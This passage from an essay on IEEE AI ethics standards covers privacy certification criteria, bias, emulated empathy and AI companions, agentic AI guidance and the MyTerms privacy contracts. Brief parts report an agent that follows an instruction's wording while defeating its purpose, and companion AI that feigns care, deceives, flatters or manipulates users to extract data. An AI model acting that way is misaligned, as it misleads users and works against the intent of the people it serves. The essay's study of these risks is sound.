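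The programme began with transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and later added privacy and responsible governance. IEEE has published part of the privacy criteria. Patricia Shaw chaired the small group of volunteers that developed them, with Hessami as technical editor. Over 16 workshops, the group mapped what helps privacy ("drivers") and what harms it ("inhibitors"). It settled on seven drivers, including human oversight and users' awareness that they are dealing with an AI system, and five inhibitors, including malicious breaches and pressure from governments to hand over data. The group included inhibitors because it thought that staffing, technology or management problems often defeat good intentions.

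The group then turned each factor into requirements, some mandatory and some recommended, and assigned them to developers, integrators, operators, maintainers or regulators. Each requirement comes with a list of acceptable evidence. For the governance driver, that might be an operations manual or a chart showing who is responsible for privacy. Assessors normally score the evidence from 1 to 5, with 3 as the usual pass mark, whereas P7001 uses a yes-or-no test.

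The number of requirements depends on how much harm the system could do. A low-impact product has to meet the fewest, and one that could injure people or damage their well-being has to meet them all.

These criteria are not an IEEE standard, as IEEE states in capital letters at the front of the privacy document. They did not go through the ballot that IEEE 7000 had to pass. The privacy group had five listed members. IEEE also warns that the certification will become outdated without regular updates.

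In his workshop slides *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (2024), Hessami argues that AI systems can undermine human rights and that uncertainty about these systems calls for precaution. Independent assessors can show that a company has taken proper care and can also point out its shortcomings, which he considers a basis for public trust.

Companies seeking product certification in 2026 go through four phases. They agree on the scope of the assessment with IEEE, a risk profile determines which criteria apply, authorised assessors examine the evidence, and a successful product receives a mark. IEEE also certifies individuals with at least a year's experience of using AI, after training and an exam. It licenses its course to teaching institutions, and a practical class qualifies people as lead assessors. The framework IEEE now advertises covers transparency,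 accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, but not the responsible governance criteria.

### Open values and fixed criteria

IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd seem to take opposite approaches. Under IEEE 7000, a "value lead" guides the team through the process, and Spiekermann and Winkler want this person to keep ready-made lists of values from the team at the start. They describe students in Vienna who analysed an app for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and decided that privacy was the main ethical issue. A second group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, decided that the most important value was helpfulness, because the app could bring a sales assistant quickly.

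The example is weaker than it looks, since the second group had also met the customers, which may have mattered more than not having seen a list. IEEE 7000 also still uses some lists. When leaders rank the values, they have to consider existing ethical guidelines, and Spiekermann and Winkler would have them check laws and human rights agreements too. In the fashion shop, that would move privacy back up the ranking.

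CertifAIEd starts from the list. An assessor could examine the shop's app for privacy, but the programme has no set of criteria for helpfulness. It also has no obvious place for the telemedicine company's promise to find specialists for poor patients, which goes well beyond avoiding algorithmic bias.

Hessami does not seem to have addressed this tension directly. The closest he comes is profiling, his term for adapting the programme's general criteria to a particular sector, such as health or finance. According to the privacy document, a profile can also reflect a culture's priorities and vocabulary. Profiling changes what privacy or transparency requires in a given setting, but it does not let stakeholders add a value that the programme's experts left out.

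There is a good reason for fixed criteria, since buyers learn little from a mark if every company is assessed on values of its own choosing. But IEEE could also certify the process, as Havens originally wanted. Assessors would check whether a company had consulted the right people and met the resulting requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler propose something similar, using the measurable thresholds in a company's own records for certification. For now, a company could use IEEE 7000 to find out what matters to its stakeholders and CertifAIEd to have four common concerns checked, but the mark would not cover everything the company had found.

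### Evidence of use

The best evidence that IEEE 7000 changes products comes from the people who developed the method. After a trial on UNICEF's Yoma platform, its chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams in three case studies found ten times as many potential harms as they would have with ordinary development methods. These studies do not compare finished products, so they do not show whether finding more harms led the teams to prevent more of them.

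In the telemedicine case, the chief executive rejected the researchers' recommendation to put knowledge first. The researchers concluded that managers are reluctant to rethink a product once its business purpose is fixed. A company with an existing product must be ready to invest heavily, and may have to drop suppliers that will not open their systems to inspection. Spiekermann herself has asked whether anyone will bother with a method that takes more time and effort.

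The City of Vienna is CertifAIEd's most prominent customer. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, says on IEEE's website that Vienna wanted international expertise on data protection and had its AI program ethically certified. Vienna was a founding member of CertifAIEd, though, so its decision is weaker evidence of demand than a newcomer's would be. In his slides, Hessami also mentions pilot projects in community and financial services.

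### Hessami and Watson on agentic AI

Hessami has since turned to agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with limited supervision. His main collaborator is Nell Watson, who worked on P7001 and the CertifAIEd privacy criteria and voted in the ballot on IEEE 7000. *Safer Agentic AI* (Watson and Hessami, 2026) offers guidance to senior managers who have to deploy such systems. It grew out of a working group of 25 specialists in AI, law, ethics and safety engineering.

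The method is recognisably CertifAIEd's. An early outline, *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (2024), again sorts the subject into drivers and inhibitors, this time weighted by importance. The most important driver is goal alignment, which means making sure a system pursues the goals people intended. The strongest inhibitor is the growth of the systems' capabilities.

*A Blueprint for Safer Agentic AI Adoption*, a Kogan Page article based on the group's work, describes the risks in more practical terms. An agent may follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and one with access to many company systems can spread a mistake through all of them. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure began with the training, the instructions or the agent's interpretation of them, and existing liability rules were not written for such cases. Hessami and his colleagues had already argued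 in the CertifAIEd privacy criteria that responsibility stays with the people and organisations that create a system, because assigning any of it to the system itself would be premature.

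## Chairs of the standards on bias, emulated empathy and privacy terms

Ansgar Koene, Ben Bland and Andrew McStay, unlike Hessami, wrote openly about the debates in their working groups while the drafting was still going on. Doc Searls has mostly written about what he hopes his group's standard will change.

### Ansgar Koene and algorithmic bias

Any system that gives some people different results from others can be accused of bias, whether it ranks search results, recommends products or watches a shop for thieves. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018) explain in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* how the working group planned to help developers find and reduce unintended, unjustified or inappropriate bias. Bias is unjustified if a system treats people differently based on criteria that nobody has given an operational reason for using. It is inappropriate if it is legally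 or morally unacceptable in the society where the system operates, for instance because results differ sharply by race or gender.

The paper uses the example of an online shop building a recommendation system. Early on, the developer lists likely customers and looks for groups that need special consideration, such as people with visual impairments. When the developer assembles test data, the standard points to ways to check that every group is well enough represented. Throughout, the developer has to state which criteria the system uses, why they are relevant, and why they are legally and socially appropriate. The shop can use this record to answer customers, competitors or regulators who challenge its recommendations. The analysis also shows which new uses would need more testing, such as recommending to a different age group.

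The definition of "unjustified" is weak because a criterion no longer counts as unjustified once the developer gives an operational reason for it, good or bad. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the rule against inappropriate bias, which depends on local law and morals.

The group's hardest choice was probably which bias to accept. According to IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, an article from late in the drafting, members quickly realised their goal was to help organisations use bias intentionally, not to eliminate it. Christopher Clifton, the vice chair, gives the example of a shop's credit card. Most people expect the algorithm to be biased against applicants who cannot repay, and an algorithm with no bias would decide at random. The goal was less of a discovery than the article suggests, since an early outline in UnBias' *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)*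 already accepted justified bias as a fundamental part of decision making.

In the same article, Koene suggests that a difference in results is probably unwanted bias if it cannot be traced to differences in the input that matter for the task. This test catches arbitrary discrimination but not every kind that the 2018 paper calls inappropriate. For example, ability to repay matters for lending. If it is lower on average among a minority, a lender could pass Koene's test and still turn down far more applicants from that minority.

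Koene's working group had 78 participants in early 2018, split roughly equally between universities, industry and civil society. Of the 39 who gave a location, 26 were in North America or Western Europe. Koene and his colleagues call this a strong bias that they had not yet resolved.

The group spent its first eight months recruiting and exploring the subject in monthly calls. Members proposed opening chapters on the law, psychology and cultural context of bias, which are unusual in an industry standard. The paper defends them as a way to get designers to think about the ethics instead of ticking boxes. A participant who knew how companies deal with standards proposed an annex of cases that would help people argue at work for using the standard. One case was a beauty contest in which the judging algorithm appeared to favour lighter skin. In January 2018 the group moved on to detailed drafting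 and asked every member to take responsibility for particular chapters, ideally in teams of at least two.

According to the paper, publication was expected two and a half to three years after the original proposal. The group first met on 5 May 2017, and IEEE published the standard on 24 January 2025, more than seven and a half years later. By then Gerlinde Weger was chair and Koene had moved to the consultancy EY, but he still promoted the standard. The programme for the Internet Governance Forum's *Context Dependent AI Governance* (2025) lists him as organiser and moderator of a session on the standard, with Weger as a speaker.

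The finished standard centres on a "bias profile", which sets out what a system is for, who uses it and whom it affects. An organisation uses the profile to decide whether to fix the algorithm or stop using the system. It should repeat this regularly and whenever it puts the system to a new use. Clare James, a member of the group, warned that some companies may find this "challenging to their self-image".

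### Ben Bland and emulated empathy

IEEE 7014 covers systems that detect, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Bland chaired the group, which began work in 2019. McStay, then a member, described an early stage of the work in Emotional AI Lab's *Berlin, IEEE, #P7014 and The Sprint*, written that October after IEEE brought all the P7000 groups to Berlin for a week. About 16 of the 7014 group's roughly 60 members came, and a disproportionate number were from North America and Europe.

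McStay was struck by how differently people thought. The engineers wanted clear diagrams and actions, while he and the other "woolly folk" kept finding exceptions. After days of talk and very little writing, he wondered whether the week would be a waste of money. But on the last morning, the group took three hours to produce a draft structure that left room for later disagreements.

*Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), published in Technology and Society, is the fullest account from Bland's time as chair. He and eleven others, including McStay, contributed to it, so it gives the group's view and not just his own. By December 2020 the group had 28 voting members and 85 interested participants.

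The group's main dilemma was how far to tell developers what is right. Members generally agreed that they should not prescribe one set of ethics as correct in every circumstance. But if the guidance was too open to interpretation, it might have little force, or companies might use it for "ethical whitewashing", citing the standard to look responsible without changing much. The group decided to combine requirements with tools that developers could use to assess their own products. Self-assessment helps a conscientious developer, but a company that wants to whitewash its product can give itself a good result, so the requirements have to prevent that.

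The dilemma reflected a deeper disagreement about whether ethical questions have universal answers. Some members believed they do, if people can state the problems clearly enough, while others thought that ethics depends on local and social context. According to the article, the group had not reconciled these views but found the arguments useful for exposing assumptions.

This is one of the article's ten lessons. Several others are about working together, by listening, agreeing on a common vocabulary, bringing technical and non-technical people together, and letting specialists lead on their subjects while welcoming dissent. The group also considered its diversity a work in progress. It thought the least it could do was be open about its membership, so that outsiders could judge whose norms were likely to shape the text.

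Members found it productive to start from specific uses and work out whom each would help or harm. They wanted to write for users, policymakers and marginalised groups as well as engineers, and they proposed testing the draft with groups such as AI developers and data scientists. They had also learned from other working groups to plan publicity early, and had set up a subgroup for it.

All this advice came from the middle of the project. AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Ethical Considerations In Emulated Empathy In Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2024) gives the standard's publication date as 28 June 2024, five years after the project started.

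### Andrew McStay and AI partners

In his Berlin post, McStay also argued that voluntary standards are useful because laws differ around the world and rarely deal with the details of particular technologies and business cultures. He considered complying with the law a good start, but said a standard can go further and can also provide advice to data protection authorities. He thought P7014 had an advantage over general discussions of AI ethics because it dealt with only one aspect of AI.

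By August 2024 McStay was chairing the follow-up project, P7014.1, with Bland as vice chair. In a newsletter interview for IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology, McStay said that some countries do not intend to pass detailed AI laws and prefer "soft law", which includes technical standards, so an ethical standard matters more there.

P7014.1 covers general-purpose AI that people use as a companion, assistant or adviser. McStay distinguishes between strong and weak empathy. Someone who sees a stranger lost in a building knows the feeling of mild panic and may feel compelled to help, which is strong empathy. A machine can observe signs of panic and respond appropriately, which is weak empathy. Weak empathy can be useful, but he thinks people must not mistake it for strong empathy, and a system must never pretend to care in order to extract personal data.

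This made deception a difficult subject for the group, since even a helpful companion may appear to feel something it does not. Members discussed the problem in *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024), and two of them took it further that December in a white paper, *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024). Bakir and McStay acknowledge that many people instinctively reject the idea of a deceptive AI partner, but they consider a wider range of positions before reaching a conclusion. McStay recalls that one member worried about knowing too little about AI models but turned out to be a world authority on deception.

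His main complaint about the process was the timing of meetings. The group's members were spread unevenly across the world, and he called this a fairness problem caused by time zones, not ill will. Only very committed volunteers will join a call in the middle of the night, and he admitted that he was not keen to do so himself, though as chair he had to attend every call. He wanted IEEE to let members contribute and vote at different times, and argued that it could do so because governments and large companies already do.

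The group's timetable illustrates the problem. According to IEEE SA, the group met for 90 minutes at 14:00 UTC on the fourth Wednesday of each month. In July that is 3 p.m. in Wales, where McStay works, and 7 a.m. in California, but 11 p.m. in Tokyo and midnight in Sydney.

Asynchronous voting would solve only part of this. The model rules already allow votes between meetings, but a newcomer in Sydney would still have to stay up past midnight at least twice to earn voting rights. IEEE would also need to let people earn them through written contributions, or rotate the meeting times.

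Even so, P7014.1 was by far the quickest of the four projects. It was approved as a project in March 2024, and the board approved the text on 12 February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The group could build on IEEE 7014, and McStay said in the interview that the draft was already "quite advanced" after only a few meetings.

The result is a recommended practice with 29 recommendations, which apply from the first concept of a product to its withdrawal. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, published by McStay's own research group, summarises what it asks of developers:

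- Be open that the product is a machine, and about its limits, and do not deceptively imitate real people.
- Never blur the difference between performing care and feeling it.
- Avoid manipulation, flattery and tricks that keep people talking, and design for their well-being instead of the time they spend on the app.
- Protect children and vulnerable people by design.
- Respect intimate data, including emotional and biometric signals.
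- Check facts, address bias and do not overstate what the system understands.

The document also covers emotional dependency, sexual interaction, users in a mental health crisis, and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead. The lab hopes regulators and courts will cite it as evidence of what counts as reasonable design. That would give a voluntary document some of the force McStay was asking about in 2019, but a court would have to choose to rely on it.

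### Doc Searls and privacy terms

When people visit a website, they normally accept its terms. IEEE 7012, nicknamed MyTerms, reverses this so that the website accepts theirs. Searls, a journalist and the author of *The Intention Economy*, called it "a complete script flip" at the standard's London launch, according to InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026). The text of the standard, published by IEEE (2026), describes the procedure:

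1. A person chooses a preferred privacy agreement from a short public list kept by a neutral organisation, usually a nonprofit. They can also choose an acceptable second option.
2. The person's software agent, which may be as simple as a browser plug-in, offers the agreement to the website's agent before any personal data changes hands.
3. The website accepts, proposes one alternative from the list, or refuses.
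4. If they agree, both agents sign, and each side keeps an identical copy. If not, the person's agent records the refusal.

The strictest sample agreement allows the website to deliver its service and nothing else. A person might prefer this but tolerate analytics and tracking by the website itself. If the website asks for analytics alone, the person's agent can accept, because this is within the person's limits. If the website also asks to build a profile of the person, the agent ends the process. The website gets only one counter-offer, which gives it a reason not to ask for more than it needs. A website that refuses the terms still may not bar the person from free or public information.

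The sample terms give two contradictory explanations of the symbols for "optional" and "required", which is awkward in a standard about machine-readable agreements. As a result, it is unclear when a website must let people take their data elsewhere. The samples are not binding, and the nonprofit Customer Commons keeps newer versions online.

The central design choice was to use contracts instead of requests or consent. Searls defends it in *Digital Omnibus Article 88b needs to be about contract, not just consent*, a post on the blog of ProjectVRM, his long-running project to give customers more power. He argues that requests failed because websites could ignore Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, and that consent fails because people who click on a cookie notice have no record of what they agreed to and no way to check whether the website complied. EU data protection law also recognises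 contracts as a legal basis for using personal data, and a contract with matching records gives both sides evidence in a dispute.

Searls says much less about what happened inside the working group. He traces the idea to the 2000s and says that in 2017 IEEE approached Customer Commons, a spin-off of his project, and offered to host the work. IEEE (2026) dates the approval of the standards project to December 2017 and the standard's publication to 20 January 2026. Searls counts nine years in all and, in ProjectVRM's *MyTerms Mojo*, describes the document as 47 pages long and relatively concise. He could not share the draft, but he explained that it deliberately left the choice of technology open. Only 23 people voted in the final ballot, compared with 77 for IEEE 7000. The 23 included the vice chair, the editor and the secretary, but not Searls.

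Leaving the technology open meant that others had to work out the details later. IETF's *MCNP* (2026), a draft specification from May, proposes how to host, negotiate, sign and audit the agreements. IEEE has also started an activity to encourage adoption, and its *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* lists training, certification programmes and a white paper among its goals.

Searls admits that the idea "hardly seems thinkable to the status quo", but points out that people once said the same of the internet and email. He expects companies that accept MyTerms to face less legal risk and keep more of their customers. He also wants the EU to recognise such contracts in its proposed Article 88b, on machine-readable privacy choices. The main online advertising lobby wants the article deleted.

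Money is a more immediate problem. Searls uses Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the standard licences that many artists use, as his model for Customer Commons. He estimates that Creative Commons needed $1 million to launch and later $1–3 million a year. He multiplies these figures by 1.5 for inflation, so Customer Commons would need about $1.5 million to start and up to $4.5 million a year. He names Consumer Reports and MyData Global as allies, and Mozilla as a possible one.

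The standard requires whoever keeps the list to be neutral, so Customer Commons also has to persuade companies that it is. That could be difficult, since its purpose is to strengthen customers against companies, and Searls mentions a customers' union as one idea for its future.

The biggest obstacle is that websites have to agree to their visitors' terms. Searls himself says the advertising industry depends on tracking and treats privacy fines as a cost of doing business. A company that already collects little data can sign the strictest terms at almost no cost, but one that depends on tracking would give up its income. It will probably refuse unless many of its visitors insist on their terms or a law requires it to accept them.
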